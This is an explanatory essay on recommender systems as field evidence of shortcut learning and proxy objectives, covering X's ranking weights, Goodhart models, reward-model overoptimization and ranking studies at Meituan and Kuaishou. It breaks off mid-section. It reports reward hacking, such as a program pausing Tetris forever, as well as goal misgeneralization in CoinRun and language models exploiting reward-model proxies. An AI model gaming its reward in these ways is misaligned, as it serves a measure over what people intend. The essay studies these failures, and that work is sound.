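# Deployed recommender systems as field evidence of shortcut learning and proxy objectives

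## What a recommender optimises and how proxies and shortcuts enter

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a stock too large to browse, such as social media posts, videos, songs, products or job advertisements. The first ones appeared in the mid-1990s. GroupLens, a system for the discussion network Usenet, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke and then predicted a reader's ratings from those of readers with similar tastes. Netflix began with star ratings. But most people do not rate what they read or watch. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, describes how designers turned to things that users do anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

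Replacing ratings with clicks had a drawback, because a rating is at least an attempt to state what an item was worth, whereas a click is only a sign of it. The intended objective is what the builders or users want from the system, such as content that people are glad to have seen. Clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the intended one. Recorded behaviour of this sort, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares, is usually called engagement.

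### How a feed gets made

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender's code since 2023, which gives the public an unusually full view of a large recommender. The 2025 release left out the most informative part, the real values of the ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 30 ranking weights in it, all set to a default of zero. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X added the working values on 13 August 2026. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code, but the code is enough to show how the parts of the recommender fit together.

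When a user opens the For You feed, the system first retrieves a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August 2026 code, puts it at a few thousand. To find posts by strangers, the newer system turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

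A neural network then estimates, for every candidate, how likely the viewer is to take each of a list of actions. The 2025 model made 15 such predictions and the 2026 model makes about 60, including whether the viewer will like, reply to or repost the post, copy its link or follow its author, as well as whether they will mute, block or report. A few outputs are quantities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

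The system then needs a single number to sort by, and it gets one from the value formula, a weighted sum of the predicted actions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted probability (or quantity) and each w is a weight that engineers choose. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model gives a post a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report. The like and the reply add 0.05 each and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the score is 0.0766. If the author is a stranger to the viewer, the score is multiplied by 0.75, which reduces it to about 0.057.

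These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and the formula contains no count of past likes or reports. Many people therefore misread the weights after the release when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). A large weight also does not necessarily show that the company prizes an action. Comments in the code explain that the weights also compensate for rarity, because reports are so uncommon that a small weight on them would have no effect. The weights also change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest release, lists the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August and −55.72 by December, and the weight on a like as now 0.708.

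The choice of actions in the formula matters as much as their weights. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out implicit signals such as pausing over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* treats this as a strength, because people linger over trashy posts they would never share. The August 2026 formula includes viewing time, weighted at 0.004 per second. Arithmetically, 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

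After computing the sum, the system makes some adjustments. For example, it reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5 per cent of its score so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. It then selects 50 posts, drops those that fail a final visibility check and displays 35.

Shortcuts depend on what happens after a post is displayed. The system records what it showed and how the user responded, and these logged data supply the labels for the next round of training, such as whether the viewer liked the post. A post that the previous version never showed has no label. The system's choices therefore shape its own next training data, which creates a feedback loop. X's code partly remedies this with an exploration rule that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, where it may collect some responses.

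Engineers commonly check a new version of a recommender in two ways before releasing it to everyone. They first compute an offline metric, a score on logged data held back from training, without showing users anything new. Then they run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users of the live system get the new version. The A/B test gives much stronger evidence, but only about the outcomes someone chose to record, so if that outcome is clicks, a ranker that gets more clicks passes.

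### A wrong target and a wrong cue

Suppose a video site has two candidates for the top of a home page. The figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 displays | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 120 |
| Satisfied viewers | 60 | 96 |

A ranker that optimises clicks puts A first because A gets more clicks, and its predictions may be perfect. But A leaves 70 per cent of the people who click on it dissatisfied, compared with 20 per cent for B. More data, a larger network or a better architecture would only make the ranker put A first more reliably, because the fault is in the target. Partnership on AI describes clickbait in terms of this gap between what users click and what they value.

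Fixing a wrong target means changing what the system optimises, and the value formula shows how large the change must be. Suppose the site adds predicted satisfaction to the score. With equal weights on a click and a satisfied viewer, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.216, so A still ranks above B. B moves ahead only when satisfaction has more than about 2.2 times the weight of a click. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has added a better signal to its formula even though the order of the feed has not changed.

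Suppose the site instead trains a ranker on satisfaction alone. In its logged data, the videos that satisfied people mostly had plain thumbnails, because careful makers happened to favour them. Thumbnail style is easier to extract than the quality of a twenty-minute video, so the network relies on style. It ranks B first and does well on held-out data. Then other creators notice which thumbnails get shown and copy them. Video A acquires a plain thumbnail, and the ranker predicts that it will satisfy as many people as B, but it still satisfies 60 in 1,000. This time the training target was right, but the ranker relied on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the training label in the collected data but fails when conditions change or when somebody exploits it.

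A wrong target and a wrong cue look the same from outside, since both put a poor video at the top of the page, but they need different tests and repairs. Comparing the proxy with a separate measure of the intended objective on the same items, as the table does, can reveal a wrong target. Changing the suspected input while holding the content fixed can reveal a wrong cue, as can testing the model on items from after the copying began. Reweighting the formula won't stop a satisfaction model from relying on thumbnails, and a ranker whose target is clicks will still have the wrong target after training on fresh data.

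In the table, clicks and satisfaction disagreed from the start, but in real cases a proxy or cue often tracks the intended objective reasonably well in past data, then stops doing so once a system selects strongly for it or conditions change. This is called proxy misgeneralization, and it can happen to a target as well as a cue. Replies on X are a likely example. A reply may once have been decent evidence of a worthwhile post, but when replies raise a post's score, authors have a reason to provoke them. According to Mick, X now has labels for posts that push people to reply, and by the company's description a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the last switch in this mechanism is on. The model's predictions may be entirely accurate, since people do reply to such posts, but the replies are no longer good evidence that a post is worthwhile.

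### What researchers mean by a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image and language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real-world use. Some rules that fit the training data also work on new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests. Shortcuts are rules that pass this test but fail on examples from a systematically different source.

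In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but it failed when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Tests on pictures from the original source could not have revealed this, because position and shape always agree in those pictures. An offline metric for a recommender is the same kind of test, because the held-out records come from the same log as the training records, collected under the same earlier ranker.

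Geirhos and colleagues, however, also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, as when a program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The program did exactly what its reward measured, so the problem was a wrong target rather than a misleading cue. Grouping it with the stars and moons example hides the fact that the two problems need different fixes.

Later surveys have tried to define spurious correlations more precisely. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls a link between an input and a label spurious because it tends to change when real-world data shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the task, for which someone has to decide which inputs are relevant. Any correlation between the label and an irrelevant input is spurious, however strong,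 and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. By this definition, a thumbnail style that predicted satisfaction perfectly in the log would still be a spurious cue.

Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as water birds appearing mostly against water. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the water-bird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Logged recommender data is prone to the second kind because an earlier ranker chose every item in it. Showing users a broader sample of items would weaken those correlations. It would not weaken a correlation that exists in the world, for instance if careful video makers everywhere preferred plain thumbnails.

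*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning mathematically by splitting a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part supplies during training, but adds none in deployment. Shortcut learning occurs when the predictor relies on the spurious part. This division between training and deployment is somewhat too sharp for a live feed, where the cue weakens gradually as creators copy a style. Unlike in the cow, bird and X-ray examples, the model also helps to cause the change that makes its cue unreliable, because ranking plain thumbnails higher gives creators a reason to copy them.

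Whether a cue counts as spurious depends on what one wants from it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the research literature and found that few papers use the statistical definition of spurious, a correlation without causation. Researchers instead ask whether the cue is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether its use does harm. The thumbnail passes the human test, because viewers themselves judge videos by their thumbnails, but it fails the generalisation test as soon as creators start copying thumbnails. Generalisation matters most for a system in live use, and it is the test an engineer can actually run.

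Running that test requires a suspected shortcut, though, and these are harder to identify in newer systems. X published a rebuilt recommender in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the notes that accompany the code, the engineers removed every hand-engineered feature and now rely on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which learns its cues from users' engagement history. An engineer who suspects a shortcut in such a model has no list of hand-made inputs to check. However, X's head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders can now run the ranker, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, so they could in principle alter a post and see whether its score changes.

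### Recommenders as a test case for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders are a good place to work on it. They wrote that large recommenders optimise metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They also argued that recommenders already present several problems that would arise with far more capable AI, such as learning what people value from sparse feedback, withstanding adversaries who probe for weaknesses, and explaining a choice to the person it affects. Because billions of people use these systems, researchers would learn quickly whether an idea works.

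The essay gives a rough guess that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the general problem, but allows that the figure could be 0.1 or 90 per cent. It also warns that success with feeds might breed false confidence about more powerful systems. The original text listed radicalisation and damage to relationships among the side effects of recommenders. A note added in October 2021 concedes that the evidence for such concrete harms was quite weak and speculative, but says that the main argument does not depend on it. That seems right, because a gap between clicks and satisfaction is a misaligned objective whether or not anyone is radicalised.

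Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew the same connection from the engineering side in a 2020 paper, *What are you optimizing for?*, which Partnership on AI listed first in its reading list on the subject. In this approach, alignment largely means turning an abstract aim into something a system can measure repeatedly, then noticing where the measure and the aim diverge.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to the Vendrov and Nixon essay that it was unclear what alignment meant in practice or how anyone would measure it. The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so the systems were already aligned in a basic sense, and that without a measurement nobody could tell whether a change was progress. The discussion that followed raised a harder problem, since people might say they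 want uplifting documentaries but mostly watch crime shows. If a service recommended what subscribers said they wanted and more of them left, it is not obvious what that would prove about their real preferences.

Beating a random selection is a very weak test. The click ranker in the example above passes it easily if the rest of the catalogue is dull, and still picks the wrong video. But the demand for a measurement is fair, and much of the writing on recommenders and their harms does not meet it. Surveys are a partial answer. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were. A model can learn to predict the answers, and the prediction can be added to the value formula. However, few people answer surveys, those who do are not typical, and a model trained on few labels is less accurate. A survey answer is also a proxy, though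 usually a closer one than a click. Surveys still provide a second measurement, independent of the first, and the engineer's complaint can't be answered without one.

The objection and the two-video example together yield four questions to put to any report of a failing recommender:

1. Did the proxy rise? If clicks or viewing time did not go up, the system may simply have worked badly, and there is no sign that it succeeded at the wrong thing.
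2. Did anyone measure the intended objective separately, through a survey, human judges or some later outcome? A rise in clicks alone is compatible with happier users.
3. Did anyone identify the responsible cue, or the responsible term in the value formula? A poor item at the top of a feed does not reveal whether the target or the cue put it there.
4. Did changing it help? The best evidence is an A/B test in live use that reports the separate measure alongside the proxy, since a new version can improve either one at the expense of the other.

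## What theory and laboratory experiments predict

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version is precise enough to test on a feed. A ranker that selects strongly for clicks might benefit viewers somewhat less than its scores suggest, not benefit them at all, or harm them. The outcome depends on how clicks err as a proxy for value to viewers.

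### Value plus independent error

Write an item's proxy score as

M = V + X

where V is the item's value to the viewer and X is the error, meaning everything else that moves the score. Suppose that V and X both follow a bell curve around zero and that neither carries any information about the other. Their variances then add up, so Var(M) = Var(V) + Var(X). The error contributes nothing to the covariance between V and M, which is simply Var(V). For bell curves, the expected value at a given score m is the score times that covariance divided by Var(M):

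E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are then 1 and 4, so on average a fifth of any score is value. The score has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. An item two standard deviations above the mean therefore scores 4.47, of which an average of 0.89 is value and 3.58 is error. About one in six items with that score has less value than the catalogue average.

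A feed shows the top-scoring items from a pool. The best-scoring of 1,000 items has a score on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected value is only 1.45 standard deviations above the mean. A ranker that could observe value directly would achieve 3.24. The ratio of 1.45 to 3.24, about 45 per cent, is the correlation between score and value, and it is the same for a pool of any size. With errors of this kind, selecting from a larger pool always raises expected value, but by less than it raises the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same relationship to argue that if true value falls while the proxy rises, there must be another cause.

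A real ranker's error combines the gap between clicks and value with the gap between predicted and actual clicks. Suppose the two are independent and contribute 3 and 1 to a total error variance of 4. A perfect click predictor removes only the 1, which raises the expected value of an item scored two standard deviations above the mean from 0.89 to 1.00. The gain is small because most of the error comes from the gap between clicks and value.

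### Heavy tails and trade-offs

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. As a crude imitation with invented figures, suppose one item in 1,000 has an error of +10, perhaps because of an unusually clickable title, and the rest have no error. The top-scoring item has an average true value of about 2.3 in a pool of 100, but about 1.4 in a pool of 1,000. The larger pool gives the viewer a worse pick on average because it usually contains an item with the +10 error, which gets the top score whatever its value.

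*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an item's score as the sum of its value and an error, and proves how the average value of items above a threshold score behaves as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back toward the average for all items, because an extreme score is then usually due to the error alone. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

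*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case in which value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a typical heavy-tailed distribution. In this case, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and value. A correlation of 0.9 is enough for selecting the top 49 per cent, but selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. X's feed keeps about 50 of some 1,700 candidates, or 3 per cent, which by this formula requires a correlation of roughly 0.9996. Probably no engagement signal comes close. This case is unfavourable, however. In another of the paper's examples, value also has a heavy tail, and harm appears only when about one item in four million is selected.

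Ranking by a proxy can do harm even without heavy tails if error and value are negatively correlated. For example, a headline that withholds the point of a story gains clicks through the same omission that makes it worse. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the standard deviations are 1 for value and 2 for error, a correlation of r between them changes the numerator of the formula to 1 + 2r. At r = −0.5, the score carries no information about value. At r = −0.75, an item two standard deviations above the mean scores 2.83 but has an expected value of −0.71, which is worse than the average for items chosen at random.

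El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has a thicker tail for worse items. Expected value then falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which value is lowest where the proxy is highest. A decent correlation between proxy and value across all logged items is therefore weak evidence about the few items the proxy ranks highest.

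### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) traces the trade-off between value and error to limited resources. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each attribute uses up resources, and a machine has an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the machine settles in the state that scores highest on its objective, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the objective includes.

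One illustration is a feed whose total benefit is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, leaving out diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

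Suppose the ranker's objective includes only two of a feed's four attributes. Those two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total true benefit of 17.6. As the ranker shifts resources toward the attributes in its objective, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the two in the objective reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. A platform that checked the true benefit during the early part of this run would have found that its proxy worked.

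Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove, under a technical condition, that optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes total benefit below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The philosopher Sven Neth objects in a forthcoming paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, that attributes may not be able to fall that far. A poor feed with all four attributes at 3 has a total of 12, and the same optimisation raises it to 14.1. Neth also objects that the technical condition excludes every measure of benefit that has a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail under those measures too.

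Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy fully must then leave people worse off than they were. The feed that starts at 17.6 meets this condition (with one attribute at zero, the best attainable total is 17.3), and the feed that starts at 12 does not. We should therefore expect more harm from optimising a feed that was fairly good to begin with. These results don't show how long the decline takes, and a platform that stops optimising early may end up with a better feed than it started with.

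### Users who regret what they watch

A platform with good intentions and perfect measurements of behaviour can still misjudge what its users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item brings an average value v and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. But with probability p, an item triggers the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next item whether or not the reflective side wants it. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips.

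A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part of p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes W. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
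| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so an A/B test that recorded only session length could not distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. If the content is any more moreish, the user stops coming, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero. If moreish items are also more valuable, though, engagement and benefit rise together for a while, then diverge.

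The sudden exit depends on users knowing what a visit is worth to them on average. People who overestimate it would keep coming after the benefit had turned negative, and the platform would get no warning. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) builds on the same model with an algorithm that maximises engagement, and extends the framework to language models that optimise human approval.

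### Whether "proxy" is the right word

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the user's real wishes are those of the reflective side. One philosophical objection is that "proxy" misdescribes the fault. A thermometer reading is a proxy for temperature because there is a temperature to measure, but if someone wants both the uplifting documentary and the crime show, there may be no single quantity that clicks fail to measure. In that case, a platform that maximises clicks has decided which of the person's wants to serve, and calling clicks a bad proxy makes that decision look like a measurement error.

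Neth criticises the practice of maximising proxies rather than the word "proxy", but the paper provides much of a reply to the objection that the word implies a hidden true number. Actual Balance requires only that some states be better than others, and some pairs of states can be left unranked. People who disagree about documentaries and crime shows can still agree that a feed with no reliable news would be worse than the present one, which is enough for the argument. Who gets to make such judgements remains an open question that measurement will not settle.

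The objection is right that "proxy" is vague, because the word covers several faults. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit some of what matters, proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly, and proxies that measure something else that correlates with what matters. For a feed, the first would need a new measurement, the second new weights in the value formula, and the third a check on whether the correlation still holds among the items the feed selects using the proxy.

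### A simulated feedback loop

The models so far treat the user's tastes as fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that changes them. Each item is a number, and the user starts with a taste of 0.2. The user's current taste is a weighted average of that original taste and everything seen so far. After each item, the user says only whether a higher or lower number would have been better, and the recommender adjusts its next item in that direction. The adjustments shrink over the run, which lasts 100 rounds.

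The researchers drew 100,000 settings for the step size and scored each one twice, once in a test version and once in a version that stood for reality. The test version gave the original taste a weight of 50 instead of 5, so it underestimated how far tastes drift. Although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the setting that scored highest in the test, with 61,099 points, got only 986 in the version that stood for reality, where the best setting got 56,539.

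The scoring formula accounts for much of the size of the collapse. A near-perfect match can score almost 100,000 points, while a miss of 0.1 scores about 100, so one lucky round can outweigh all the others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the example compelling evidence, but their more general point does not depend on it. An offline metric uses records of people from before the new system arrived, so it cannot be used to detect errors that arise because the system changes those people.

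### Over-optimised reward models

Language model developers have a problem much like that of feed developers. They train a network called a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then optimise answers against its predictions. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, just as a feed keeps the highest-ranked items from its candidate pool.

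Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then selected answers by the proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed

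R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual output, and α and β are constants for a given proxy model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers settled on this formula with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still held.

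Larger proxy models and more data reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, the proxy may learn length as a shortcut and keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the proxy was trained on the right target but learned it badly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

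Heavy tails do not seem to be responsible either. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, though they think value and error are probably not independent in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in those methods and may have made it worse, so blocking one known shortcut may not be enough.

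In the most recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as √(log D), where D is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log D) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, log D explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in D explained 57.1 per cent, so the square root is less certain than the very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log D) by only about 40 per cent.

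In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence that a proxy can usefully support grows with log D, where D is the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence requires squaring D. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks on a feed. If the result applies to feeds, a satisfaction model trained on a few thousand answers can guide only mild selection before its errors dominate.

### The program that ran past the coin

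In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a program keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the goal that earned its reward.

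A raw success rate can hide the failure. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, their program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. An engineer who suspects a shortcut in a ranker could similarly compare the ranker's score with the score obtained from the suspected cue alone.

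Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, it was enough to spread the coins over the last fifth of each level. A maze game required more variation, as the program relied on location until the target had appeared across quite a large region. Armstrong and colleagues instead used an algorithm that derived two possible goals from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a human picked the right one. This raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent, but the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. In a feed, the equivalent of a randomly placed coin is an item shown to some users even though the ranker would not have chosen it.

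Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which a system scores badly even on the reward it was trained on, from cases where the reward itself is wrong and the system scores well while doing something nobody wanted. By the same reasoning, a ranker that predicts clicks from a misleading cue should get fewer clicks in live use than its offline metric predicted. An A/B test on clicks can catch this failure, but it can't show that clicks are the wrong target.

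### What the laboratory leaves out

Aouad and colleagues could use the gold model to find the best n and stop there, whereas a platform has to infer the turning point from surveys and other partial measures. The gold and proxy models are also both neural networks and, as Gao and colleagues note, may make some of the same errors. Shared errors would make the proxies look better than they would if tested against real people's judgments.

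Creators on a platform learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it, as companies' own records show. Nobody does this in these experiments. The coin does not move to where the program is heading, and a language model writes the answers, rather than people with something to sell. Creators' adaptation introduces new errors where the ranker selects hardest, so the experiments probably understate the problem in this respect.

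The training data also differ. The reward models learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and the CoinRun program's moves affected what it saw but not where the coins were. A feed retrains on responses to its own choices. This may entrench mistakes, since users never see the items that the ranker wrongly rejects, and so their responses can't correct the error. But retraining may also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh human feedback in k rounds, instead of training the reward model once, should add βd log k to the final gold score under some simplifying assumptions. Feeds retrain often, so their shortcuts may do less damage than those in a fixed reward model, although fresh clicks can correct only a ranker's mistakes about clicks.

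## Engineering studies of shortcuts in live ranking models

Engineers at large platforms, unlike laboratory researchers, can change a ranker that millions of people use and record what happens. Some publish the results at data-mining conferences. In the most useful of these papers, the engineers identify a cue that a production model relies on too heavily, rebuild the model to rely on it less, and compare the two versions in an A/B test.

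### A model that learned who responds

The payment arm of Meituan, a Chinese e-commerce platform for services, shows each user one marketing message at a time, chosen from about 20 that staff have set up, to persuade them to take actions such as opening a particular service. *Breaker* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models for choosing the message mostly learned which users respond to any message, and little about which message suits which user.

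A model that chooses between messages for each user can predict responses accurately and still be useless for that task. Suppose one user responds to 10 per cent of messages, regardless of the message, and another responds to 1 per cent. A model that has learned only these two rates predicts responses well across users, but it gives every message for the same user the same score, so it can't choose between them.

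To look for the problem, the engineers trained LightGBM, a standard model built from decision trees, and ranked its input features by importance. The highest-ranked feature describing the message came seventh, and the top user feature was six times as important. They also compared models with and without the message features. Adding those features cut log loss, a common measure of prediction error, by only 0.00005.

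The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because log loss is insensitive to differences in how each user responds to different messages. A tiny improvement therefore does not prove that the model has failed to learn them. In one of Meituan's two datasets, only about one display in 500 led to a response. Suppose that, at this rate, every user responds 22 per cent more than their own average to half of the messages and 22 per cent less to the other half. A model that had learned this pattern would cut log loss by only about 0.00005, but it would get 22 per cent more responses than a model that picked messages at random.

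Breaker, the replacement model, sorts users into clusters and makes a separate prediction for each cluster:

P(Y | U, I) = Σ Q(Y | U, I, C) × P(C | U)

Here Y is a response, U the user, I the message and C a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters. P(C | U) is the degree to which the user belongs to a cluster. The model represents each user as a list of numbers and computes this degree from the user's distance to the cluster's centre. Q is the prediction of that cluster's own small network. If a user belongs 70 per cent to one cluster and 30 per cent to another, the final prediction is 0.7 times the first network's output plus 0.3 times the second's.

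Each small network learns mainly from the users in its own cluster, because a user's degree of membership in the cluster also scales the training signal. Users in a cluster tend to be about equally responsive, so user features no longer explain much, and the network has to reduce its error by learning which messages suit whom. A second training signal keeps the clusters distinct by pushing users closer to the clusters they already fit best. Four clusters gave the best results.

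Wang and colleagues checked whether this worked with a measure called AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen response above a randomly chosen non-response. They computed it separately for each message. Within one message only the users differ, so this AUC measures how well the model tells responsive users from unresponsive ones. It fell for most messages as training went on, which on its own would have suggested to an engineer that the model was getting worse. But recall rose, meaning that the model's first choice more often matched a message the user had responded to.

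A version with the same small networks but no clustering had a recall of 0.080 on the second dataset, compared with 0.095 for Breaker and 0.089 for the best rival. These scores are consistent with a test set of 787 positive cases, of which Breaker identified 75, the rival 70 and the version without clustering 63. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, although the first dataset, with more than five times as many responses, shows the same pattern. One strength of the data is that Meituan had assigned messages to users at random for three weeks, so no earlier ranking model had influenced the log.

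The A/B tests ran for seven days in March 2023, with each model serving millions of users a day. Breaker raised conversions by 4.93 per cent over DeepFM, a neural network, in one placement (p ≈ 0.004) and by 7.15 per cent over LightGBM in another (p ≈ 0.017). Breaker's most accurate rival in offline tests for the first placement was too slow to run live, taking 1,451 seconds to score a test set that Breaker scored in 12.

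The A/B tests show that the new model gets more conversions. Wang and colleagues did not run Breaker without clustering as a live baseline, so the evidence that the model gets them by avoiding the shortcut comes entirely from the offline comparisons.

### Video length and watch time

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had more than 320 million daily users at the time of the study. It plays videos full-screen, one after another, so there are no clicks to learn from and the main signal is how long people watch. Watch time depends heavily on video length. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that average watch time rises almost linearly with length on both Kuaishou and WeChat's video service.

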